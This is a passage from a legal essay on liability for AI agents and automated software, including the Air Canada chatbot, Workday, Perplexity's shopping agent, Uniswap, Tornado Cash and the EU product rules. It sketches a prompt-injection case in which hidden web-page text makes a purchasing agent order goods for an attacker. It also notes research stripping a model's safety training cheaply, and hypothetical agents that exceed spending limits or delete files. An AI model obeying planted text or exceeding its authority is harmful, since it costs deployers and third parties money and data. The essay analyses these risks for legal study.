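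The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, since a company is ordinarily liable for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers instead treated the misleading answer as the airline's own. He had no evidence of how the chatbot worked, but he found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate because the airline could not explain why a customer should have trusted one part of its website over another. A deployer judged by this standard is not much better off than an employer.

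In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, within 14 days. That order is the latest stage of the case, and it does not bind other courts. The tribunal decided on written submissions; Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier decisions about pre-programmed tools. The chatbot also only gave information, and a person bought the tickets.

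### Workday and the employers that used its software

Workday, the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, supplies screening software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday but none of the employers, alleging that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

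Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated "traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants," to its tools (quoted in Epstein Becker Green, *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). According to the complaint, the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, Lin reasoned, a spreadsheet vendor would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over forty. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging that the tools disproportionately affected protected groups.

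The alleged agent here is Workday, a corporation, and the software is the means by which it does the work. This is therefore not a ruling that an AI system can be a legal agent, though Chang encourages that misreading by concluding that "the algorithm was always the agent." California's regulations of October 2025 similarly define an agent as a "person" who carries out an employer's functions, including through an automated decision system.

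Mobley also used agency law to pursue the agent, whereas most plaintiffs use it to pursue the principal. This does not protect the employers, since Lin noted that they cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party. For a deployer, the ruling adds another party that might share the damages.

Control is hard to show, because an employer can't see how Workday's software ranks people, let alone direct it. Chang answers that employers keep the right to reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, override a rejection and end the contract. The right to end the contract proves very little on its own, since any customer can do that with any supplier. Overriding a rejection is better evidence of control because it is very close to giving an agent an instruction. Workday has told the court in its defense that each customer switches on and configures the features,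 which also supports Chang's point.

No one has yet proved that the software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over forty join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the company asked her to break up the age group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want.

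Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide agency separately for each job. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is true, it would weaken the plaintiffs' case on causation more than on agency. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

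### Amazon and the shopping agent

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user had agreed to what the AI agent did, but Amazon had refused to allow it. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.

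Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

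In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." In her view, a user's permission could not authorize access that Amazon had refused.

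The Ninth Circuit vacated her order on August 4 based on who had accessed Amazon's computers, without deciding whether the user's permission was enough. The federal statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user was the one gaining access.

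The judges could have seen it differently. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity," which then goes in. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the judges relied on how the product was built, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others had described in a brief. Many persistent agents run on a company's servers and contact other websites from there, and Ropes & Gray warns that this design might lead to a different result. Liability for hacking would then depend on where a program runs, which has little to do with who gave it its task.

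Of the three decisions, only this one came from an appeals court, but it concerns a temporary order and the word "access" in two statutes. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not addressing whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at what the makers of AI agents do for their users, and that a company that crosses some "currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor.

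He also considers the users, whom Amazon can still regulate through its terms of service, as the judges mentioned in a footnote. A shopper whose agent enters the store against those terms could face a claim for breach of contract, even if the shopper never read them. Users are deployers too, so a ruling that the agent is their tool could also count against them.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. The case goes back to Chesney.

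### Contracts that nobody read

American law settled one part of this subject, contract formation, a generation ago. The 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means used to start or answer a transaction without human review. The wholesaler's agent therefore formed a contract when it bought paper on a Sunday night while everyone at the firm was asleep.

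The word "agent" is misleading here too. The drafters explained that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts free to read the definition with those abilities in mind.

A federal statute of 2000 contains a similar rule with a condition. A contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." A deployer therefore cannot use the lack of human review as a defense, but it can still argue that the agent's action is not attributable to it.

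The uniform act also has a rule about errors, but it mostly protects people who deal with someone else's electronic agent. An individual who makes a mistake in such a transaction can sometimes cancel it if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake. A shopper who types 100 reams instead of 10 may be able to cancel. A wholesaler whose own agent misreads a stock record has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. If all 20 of the orders that the agent placed at ten-minute intervals through the night went to one supplier, the wholesaler has a fair argument that the supplier should have known. If they went to 20 suppliers, each saw a single ordinary order for $4,900, and the wholesaler probably has to pay them all.

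A seller's knowledge is harder to establish when the seller was also using software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's software to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the firm sued. The majority of Singapore's highest court looked at what the firm's programmer had known when he wrote the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the exchange liable for the reversal. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the person who deploys an AI agent may not have thought about prices at all. A court would then probably have to ask what a reasonable trader watching the trades would have realized.

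### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose the wholesaler's written instructions cap each order at $5,000, but the payment account has no such cap. The agent orders $14,000 of cardboard from a mill. The mill receives the order from the wholesaler's email address, with working payment details, and ships the cardboard. The wholesaler opened the account and connected the agent to it, which gave the mill good reason to think the order was genuine. The wholesaler is probably bound on either theory.

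The result could change if the agent had carried the delegated credentials that Tobin South and colleagues propose. If those credentials had shown a $5,000 limit, the mill could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to place a $14,000 order. Such credentials can therefore protect deployers as well as identify them. But if the wholesaler discovers the excess and then starts using the cardboard, it has ratified the order despite the limit.

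Forbidding an act does not reliably protect a deployer against injury claims either. Employers usually remain liable when an employee does the assigned job in a prohibited way, such as by speeding on a delivery after being told not to. By analogy, a deployer would be liable if an agent told to be truthful made a sale by lying about the product.

The analogy to employment is unhelpful when an agent does something unrelated to its task, such as deleting a supplier's files. A human's employer might escape liability for such an act, as the wholesaler did when Dana visited her sister, but Dana had purposes of her own and could be sued. If deployers escaped liability in the same way, nobody would have to compensate the victims of the strangest malfunctions. A better test would be whether the deployer's choices, such as giving a purchasing agent the power to delete files, created the risk.

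DAO cases give almost no guidance on when a deployer answers as principal for what an AI agent did. A smart contract has no instructions apart from its code, so it can contain a bug but can't disobey. The attacker who drained The DAO in 2016 used calls that the code allowed. The closest dispute, over an ignored buyback vote at Hector DAO, stalled before any judge considered the legal consequences of ignoring the voters.

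### An agent that a web page hijacks

An attacker can plant text in a web page that an AI agent reads and treats as an instruction. Suppose a hidden line on a supplier's page leads a deployer's purchasing agent to order $4,800 of toner from an honest dealer, for delivery to the attacker's address. The dealer ships the toner, and it is never recovered. Either the deployer or the dealer has to bear the loss, though both are innocent.

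Agency law has long dealt with employees who are tricked. If Dana had believed a forged memo and placed the order, the wholesaler would owe the dealer, because she had the authority to buy toner and the dealer had no reason to suspect a problem. If a thief had copied the wholesaler's letterhead and ordered the toner himself, the wholesaler ordinarily would not owe anything, because neither it nor anyone it had presented as its agent had placed the order.

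Planted text is closer to the forged memo than to the copied letterhead, because the wholesaler's own agent placed the order through the wholesaler's real account after the wholesaler let it read pages that strangers wrote. If the attacker had instead stolen the account password and sent the order from another computer, the case would resemble the copied letterhead. The dealer can't tell the two apart, because either way it receives an order from the wholesaler's account. Only the wholesaler and its platform have logs showing which happened, so a court could reasonably expect the wholesaler to produce them before excusing it from the bill.

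The attacker's position differs from the dealer's because someone who obtains a contract by fraud could not enforce it. Other victims may be worse off than the dealer. If the planted text makes the agent send customers' private records to a stranger, apparent authority does little for the customers because they made no deal with the agent. They would have to argue that the agent is like a deceived employee, who is still doing the employer's work, or prove that the deployer was careless about security.

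The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about access would also be hard to apply if planted text sent a shopper's browser into a part of a website that is closed to the shopper. The shopper's tool would have entered, but the shopper would not have intended it to. Under a statute that requires intent, perhaps only the attacker would be liable.

### An agent that outlasts its deployer's interest

Suppose a man publishes a paid newsletter and uses a persistent agent to write to former readers, sell them $60 annual subscriptions and buy advertising with the proceeds. He takes a new job and stops publishing the newsletter, but forgets about the agent, which sells another 200 subscriptions over the next five months and collects $12,000.

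An assistant's actual authority can end when circumstances change enough that the assistant should realize the principal no longer wants the work done. A human assistant would notice that there was nothing left to sell. Apparent authority lasts longer, until customers have reason to doubt it. Readers had no such reason, because the newsletter's website still worked and the payment account was still in its owner's name. The owner owes them refunds whether the authority was actual or apparent, and his loss of interest is no defense.

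The CFTC held Ooki DAO's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, responsible for what happened after they gave up the keys, and BarnBridge's founders could not avoid SEC enforcement by calling their project decentralized. A deployer should not expect to escape liability by announcing that an agent now belongs to nobody. Both matters ended in settlements, though, and the founders in both had remained active.

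A real sale can have a different effect, as it did when Zachary Coburn sold EtherDelta. If the newsletter's owner had sold the business to someone who took over its accounts and agent, later subscribers would normally hold the buyer responsible.

None of these cases involved a system that everyone had really abandoned. The newsletter's owner never voted on anything or promoted the newsletter after he left, so the CFTC's reasoning about Bean and Kistner would not apply to him. His connection to the last 200 customers is that he started the agent, gave it an account in his name and left it running. If the agent had paid for its own server from a cryptocurrency wallet for ten years, and he had died in the second year, a court would have to decide whether his estate was still the principal of a program that nobody remembered.

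## When the author of the software answers

When an AI agent harms someone, its deployer may have died, vanished or run out of money. The company that wrote the software is often easier to find and richer. Victims of cryptocurrency fraud have faced the same choice of defendant. Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York has handled two of the leading cases on when a program's author is responsible for other people's crimes. She dismissed every claim against the makers of an exchange called Uniswap, but a jury in her courtroom convicted a co-founder of Tornado Cash.

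### How scam tokens worked on Uniswap

Uniswap is a set of smart contracts for swapping one token for another. Hayden Adams invented it, and his company, Universal Navigation, does business as Uniswap Labs. The contracts hold a pool of two tokens that people trade against, rather than matching a buyer with a seller. They set the price by the formula x × y = k, where x and y are the quantities of the two tokens in the pool and k stays constant during a trade.

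A swindler can use this honestly designed software to steal, in a scheme traders call a rug pull. He creates a million new tokens and puts them in a pool with 10 Ether, which makes k equal to 10 million. A buyer then pays in 10 Ether. The pool now holds 20 Ether, so the formula leaves 500,000 new tokens in it and sends the other 500,000 to the buyer (ignoring a 0.3 percent fee). The price has quadrupled, which may attract more buyers. The swindler then withdraws everything in the pool, including the buyer's 10 Ether, and leaves the buyer with 500,000 tokens that nobody wants.

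Uniswap let token issuers stay anonymous, so in 2022 six people who had bought tokens such as Rocket Bunny and Samsung Metaverse sued Uniswap Labs, its founder Hayden Adams, a related foundation and three investment firms, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc.*, Judge Failla (2023) took the buyers' allegations as true but still dismissed the suit, writing that the buyers had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant."

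### General-purpose code and other people's fraud

Both sides accepted that the statute doesn't let private plaintiffs sue directly over running an unregistered exchange. The buyers instead asked the court to cancel their supposed contracts with the defendants, or else to treat the defendants as sellers of the tokens.

For the contract claim, Failla distinguished Labs's core contracts, which apply the same formula to every pool, from the token contracts, which the tokens' issuers write. Some of the alleged cheating happened in the token contracts. The issuers of one token had switched off the function that would have let buyers sell it. Labs's code could also carry out lawful trades, such as Ether for a tokenized version of Bitcoin. Failla concluded that the scams were collateral to Labs's code, and that it "defies logic" to hold the code's drafter liable under this statute for a third party's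 misuse.

The buyers had compared Labs to a company whose self-driving cars have flaws that kill people. Failla thought the case was more like suing a payment app over a drug deal, or suing the carmaker because somebody drove one of its cars to a bank robbery. In her examples, a human wrongdoer causes the harm and the technology works as designed. She did not consider what should happen when the car itself makes the mistake.

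In February 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with her on the federal claims in *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*. The three judges found that Labs never owned the scam tokens, and that Adams's posts about the platform's safety were too remote from the purchases to count as soliciting them. They compared Labs's contracts to the services that execute trades on a stock market. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, is not held liable as the seller of every fraudulent stock traded on it. The order is not precedent, and both courts only assumed that the tokens were securities.

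*Risley* is therefore compatible with the SEC's case against Zachary Coburn over EtherDelta. Labs, like Coburn, ran a website through which people traded, and it had removed some tokens from that site, though traders could still reach them in other ways. A regulator might have brought a case against Labs for running an exchange, but the buyers in *Risley* had to show that Labs had sold them something or had made an unlawful contract with them.

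### What the buyers would have had to prove

The appeals court sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who had wrongly thought she could decline to hear them. The buyers rewrote their complaint, and on March 2, 2026, she dismissed it again, this time with prejudice, so they cannot file it again.

A person who helps someone else commit fraud can be liable in New York only if they actually knew of the fraud and substantially assisted it. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* reports that Failla found neither. General warnings about scams did not show that Labs knew about the tokens these plaintiffs had bought, and neither did a report on scam tokens that didn't mention them. Complaints that arrived after the plaintiffs had lost their money came too late to show knowledge.

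A court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the buyers hadn't alleged that Labs suspected a particular fact and avoided checking it so it could deny knowing. Failla also reasoned that WhatsApp does not substantially assist a drug dealer who arranges a sale on it, according to National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026). Doing nothing counts as assistance only if the defendant meant to help the fraud, or consciously and recklessly ignored a duty to act.

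The buyers' claim that Labs had profited unjustly also failed. Uniswap's code contains a switch that would divert part of the trading fee from the people who fund the pools to the protocol. Nobody had turned it on by the time of the 2023 ruling, and the buyers did not allege that the defendants had collected any fees during the period at issue.

This reasoning protects the author of a general marketplace from liability for what its worst users do. But a victim would have a much stronger argument that Labs knew of the wrongdoing if she had warned it about a particular token, with evidence, while it was still helping new buyers find that token. She would still have to show that Labs had a duty to act or actively helped the wrongdoer.

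### Why a jury convicted Roman Storm

Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many depositors and lets each withdraw the same value to a new address, which hides the link between the deposit and the withdrawal. No one could alter its core smart contracts, and the founders never took custody of users' money. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that Storm's lawyers compared the service to an encrypted messaging app or a hammer, products that a maker can sell knowing that some people will misuse them.

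Both sides agreed that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that some of its use was legitimate. They disagreed about whether he had willingly joined in. His lawyers pointed to efforts to block users in certain places. Prosecutors answered that he had chosen weak safeguards because the criminals were good for business.

The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York based its case against Storm on much more than writing code. It said the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits. They continued after the FBI had publicly attributed the enormous Ronin hack to North Korea's Lazarus Group, whose money was passing through Tornado Cash. The evidence concerned particular thefts that Storm knew about while he was still in business. The buyers in *Risley*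 could not allege such knowledge.

Willkie (2025) notes that the jury deadlocked on the laundering and sanctions charges and convicted Storm only of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The underlying statute covers anyone who knowingly "conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs, or owns" such a business. It does not list writing software, but a programmer can also control, manage, or own the business.

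Mayer Brown infers that the jurors rejected Storm's argument that he had no control over who used Tornado Cash. That is plausible, but jurors don't explain their verdicts, and these jurors may have put more weight on the website, the payments or the profits.

### What counts as maintaining a service

Storm asked Failla for an acquittal, arguing that failing to prevent a bad act is different from agreeing to assist it. At a hearing in April 2026, Failla pressed the government on where the crime began. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that a prosecutor, Ben Arad, conceded that merely creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. When Failla asked whether merely maintaining it was, he appeared to say yes, because honest users' deposits make it easier to hide dirty money among them, and she told him he had been doing better before he started talking.

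Arad's argument is too broad. Under it, a company would become more culpable by attracting honest customers, because a busy service hides criminal customers better than a quiet one does. The government's narrower and better argument is that Storm kept paying for the service and profiting from it after he knew of specific thefts. Failla warned the lawyers not to read much into her questions, but according to the DeFi Education Fund, which supports Storm, she had earlier remarked that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play."

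The unresolved motion has pushed the retrial on the other two counts back to April 2027, according to The Block. Storm's lawyers also argue that prosecutors should not have tried him in New York, since he lives in Washington State. If Failla acquits him on that ground, her ruling will settle nothing about the liability of people who write software.

A Dutch court also convicted another founder, Alexey Pertsev, in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He has appealed. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the US Treasury lifted its sanctions against Tornado Cash in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled that unchangeable smart contracts are not property that the Treasury can sanction. People who ran a service can evidently still be prosecuted even when the government can't sanction its code.

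### A developer who asked in advance

Michael Lewellen wrote Pharos, a crowdfunding tool for Ethereum. He said it would never hold users' money or control their transactions. Prosecutions like Storm's made him afraid to launch it, so he asked a federal court in Texas to declare that launching it would be lawful.

On March 26, 2026, Chief Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case without answering the question. Federal courts can decide only real disputes, and someone who sues before the government has acted must show a substantial threat of prosecution. Baker McKenzie reports that O'Connor found none. The Justice Department had said in an April 2025 memorandum that it would not pursue services such as mixers for what their users did, or for unwitting violations of regulations. O'Connor also considered the existing prosecutions different because they were mainly about money laundering, whereas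 Lewellen would just be running a business.

That distinction is not very reassuring. In Storm's case the jury could not agree on money laundering, but convicted him on the money transmitting charge that Lewellen feared. The trial came after the department had issued the memorandum. A later attorney general can also withdraw the memorandum.

Lewellen responded by calling on Congress to act. Two bills pending at the time would have protected developers who don't hold or control other people's money. But cryptocurrency legislation has been hard to pass. The CLARITY Act, a much broader bill to regulate the industry, passed the House in July 2025 but failed in a Senate vote on September 15, 2026, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports.

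An AI company unsure whether a planned release is lawful would face the same obstacle in federal court. It can ask an agency for guidance or a legislature for a safe harbor, but a judge usually won't rule until somebody has been hurt or threatened with enforcement.

### Whether developers must repair what they can change

The American cases are about developers who kept a harmful service going. In the English case *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan*, the plaintiff instead complained that developers had refused to intervene. Tulip, a Seychelles company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had taken the private keys to bitcoin worth several billion dollars. The coins had not moved, but Tulip could not move them without the keys. It sued developers of four Bitcoin networks, arguing that they controlled the software and had a duty to write a patch restoring its access.

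In March 2022 the High Court found that Tulip had no arguable case. A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty that a person owes to someone who has entrusted them with something, such as money. Mrs Justice Falk thought it unrealistic to say that bitcoin owners had entrusted their property to a shifting group of programmers. She also noted that the patch would help Tulip, possibly at the expense of other users, including anyone who disputed its claim to the coins.

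The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that if a small group decided which changes went into the software, its members were making choices on behalf of owners who couldn't make them for themselves, and so might have been entrusted with the owners' property. A developer who fixed a bug was exercising that power, and it was arguable that the duty could sometimes require action as well as forbid self-dealing. The developers argued that they had no such control, because the people running the network could refuse to install a patch. Birss left this factual dispute for trial and acknowledged that a win for Tulip would significantly extend the law.

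In March 2024, a judge in a separate English case found that Wright's long-standing claim to be Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, was false. Tulip dropped its suit soon afterward, before it reached trial. The appeal ruling establishes only that the duty was arguable, on facts the court had not tested.

A company that serves an AI model from its own computers would find the developers' best defense much harder to use, because its customers normally get changes to the model without voting on them or installing anything. That doesn't make the company a fiduciary, since a contract usually defines what it owes its customers. But if an agent holds a customer's money or passwords, and only the company can repair a fault that is draining the account, Birss's reasoning about power and dependence applies at least as well as it did to Bitcoin.

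### A program that stays fixed and a model that keeps changing

The core Uniswap contracts will run the same way for as long as Ethereum exists. Uniswap Labs can publish a new version, but the old ones stay available. Most people, however, use the strongest AI models by sending each request to servers run by the developer or by a cloud company working with it. The developer of an open-weight model has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that other people can run it themselves.

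| | Uniswap's core contracts | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Computers across the Ethereum network | The developer or its cloud partner | Whoever downloaded it |
| Can the author change it? | Only by publishing a separate new version | Yes, usually for all customers at once | Only by publishing a separate new version |
| Can the author see how people use it? | Yes, but often without names | Yes, if it keeps and reads logs | Usually not |
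| Can the author cut off a user? | Only from its own website | Yes | No |

Each time a hosted model harms someone, its developer has therefore received the request, run the model and returned the result. In that respect the developer looks more like the operator of a service than the author of a finished program. Storm's prosecutors had to look beyond Tornado Cash's smart contracts for his continuing involvement, but a developer can't offer a hosted model without staying involved.

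A trained model also differs from a program that somebody wrote line by line. Labs knew exactly which formula its contracts would apply. The developer of a model chooses the data, the training methods and the tests, and learns from the tests roughly how the model will behave, but it can't list in advance everything an agent built on the model might do. A developer could argue that it should not be liable for behavior it never chose. An injured person could reply that the developer knew it was selling something unpredictable and that nobody else could have tested it as thoroughly.

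A developer can rely on *Risley* mostly when a person has misused the model to harm the victim. If a fraudster uses a hosted model to write letters to pensioners, the provider can make much the same arguments as Labs, at least until someone sends it evidence about that fraudster's account. But no criminal misused the office heating agent that shut down in a frost, and its owner had set it up sensibly. If the developer had replaced the model a week earlier and the new version had misread the forecast, the case would be close to the self-driving car that Failla set aside.

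### Europe's decision to treat software as a product

Product liability lets an injured person recover from a manufacturer by showing that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. European law has worked this way since 1985, but the original directive was written for physical goods, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

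Under the Product Liability Directive that the European Union adopted in October 2024, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court can consider the effect of a system's ability to keep learning after release.

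The directive also distinguishes fixed programs from changing ones. A manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The developer of the heating agent's model therefore could not escape liability by proving that last year's version had been safe.

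But only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Property and data used purely for work are excluded. If the burst pipe ruined the stock of the shop next door and the sofa and family photographs of a tenant upstairs, the tenant could use the directive but the shopkeeper could not. The wholesaler whose purchasing agent spent $98,000 on paper could not use it either, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

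EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft law in September 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone and has to rely on existing national law. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will govern disputes over older products for years.

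The European Commission had proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to bring by letting judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and by presuming, in some cases, that a proven fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and people with purely financial losses therefore still depend on contract and on each country's fault rules. This is a large gap for AI agents because much of what they do involves spending money.

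### American product liability and the Character.AI case

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and judges have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's statute. The court noted that the algorithm was not a tangible thing sold commercially and that it supplied information and guidance.

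The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached the opposite result. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that offers fictional companions. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app lacked adequate protections for children. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as how it handled users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

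The distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply. Age checks are clearly a design choice, and a single cruel sentence is closer to expression. A chatbot's tendency to keep a distressed teenager talking is somewhere in between, because the developer shaped it through training but the teenager experiences it only as words. Conway also declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

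Her treatment of Google may matter more for AI agents. Garcia alleged that Google had given Character.AI technology and other help, and Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. American courts usually hold component makers liable if the component itself was defective, or if they took a substantial part in building it into the dangerous product. Under that rule, a model provider has a reasonable defense if it sells general access and knows nothing of a customer's app, but a weaker one if its engineers helped design the customer's agent.

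The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, as had families who brought similar suits in other states, so no jury considered any of this. *Garcia* shows that a product claim against a chatbot's maker can survive a motion to dismiss, and it has encouraged others to try. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 and included product claims.

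These suits concern deaths, but most states don't allow a product-liability claim for a purely financial loss. The American wholesaler with too much paper is therefore in much the same position as a European one. It will have to rely on its contract with the platform, which the platform probably wrote.

### Releasing a model that nobody can recall

Releasing a model with open weights comes closest to what Labs did with its core contracts. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't switch off the copies or see what they are doing. A developer sued over such a model can point out that someone else chose the task, ran the computer and perhaps retrained the model first. That person, who is both deployer and operator, is the more natural defendant. The developer becomes important as a defendant when the deployer is broke or, like the issuers of Rocket Bunny, unknown.

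The comparison with *Risley* favors the developer in several ways. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and its developer rarely knows of any particular fraud. Holding developers liable for every user's misuse would hurt small companies and university groups most, and might leave the field to a few large firms that keep their models on their own servers. Researchers would then have fewer models whose internals they could inspect.

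On the other hand, a developer cannot undo a release, and it decides to release with more information than anyone else has. Publishing a model's weights also gives people the means to remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a model that Meta had released, for less than $200, while preserving the model's general abilities. A developer that has read such results can hardly call the removal of safeguards unforeseeable. American product law sometimes holds a manufacturer responsible for a foreseeable alteration, such as a factory owner's removal of a guard from a machine.

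Exempting open release altogether would also let a company escape liability by making a dangerous model impossible to control. The company would be liable for the model on its own servers, but not for the same model once it had published the weights. The founders of bZeroX took a similar step when they gave their keys to a DAO, and one of them told users that regulators could then do nothing.

European law takes a middle position. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts a small model online is safe from claims under it. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can legally become its manufacturer. It is less clear whether a large company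 that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is supplying them commercially, and courts will probably have to decide.

It would make sense to separate faults in the model at release from harmful changes that somebody made later. If an open-weight model recommends dangerous drug doses to people who use it as documented, the developer has the same responsibility as it would for a hosted model, except that it has no duty to fix copies it can't reach. If a fraudster retrains the model to imitate people's grandchildren on the telephone, *Risley* is the better guide. The hard case is a model that was released with dangerous abilities and safeguards that are easy to remove. The developer chose to release those abilities, though not the crime they were used for, and the DAO cases provide no precedent for deciding how much liability that choice should carry.

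## Showing fault when software made the decision

Even if a court agrees that a deployer controlled an AI agent, it may award the injured person nothing, because accident law usually also requires proof that somebody was careless. The DAO cases rarely reached that issue because most of them, like the Lido suit, concerned failures to register. A seller who should have registered a security generally has to refund the buyers no matter how careful it was, even if it took legal advice and honestly thought it was exempt.

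A few users did sue for carelessness. When the price of Ether collapsed on March 12, 2020, customers of the lending service MakerDAO lost about 120,000 Ether they had put up as collateral. They sued a foundation and a company behind the service for negligence and for misrepresenting the risks. Skadden's *Maker Defendants Win Dismissal of 'Black Thursday' Class Action* (2023), a note by the defendants' law firm, reports that Judge Maxine Chesney dismissed every claim. The dispute continued, and a year later she approved a $1.16 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *$1.16 Million Crypto Platform Class Settlement Approved by Judge* (2024).

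The exception is *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a judge explained why the people behind a DAO might owe its users a duty of care.

### How one email emptied two blockchains

The bZx trading service, later renamed Ooki, took users' deposits on three blockchains: Ethereum, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain. The *First Amended Complaint* (2022), which the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed for nineteen users, quotes bZx web pages headed "Security Is Our Priority" and "World Class Security." The site also advertised audited smart contracts and an insurance fund.

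On November 5, 2021, a developer working for the DAO received an email with a Word document attached. Malicious code in the document gave an attacker the passphrase to his personal wallet, which gave access to the keys to bZx's contracts on Polygon and Binance Smart Chain. The attacker drained the contracts on both blockchains, then altered them to take more tokens from users who had given the contracts unlimited permission to move their funds. The attacker stole about $55 million in total. The nineteen plaintiffs lost between about $800 and $450,000 each.

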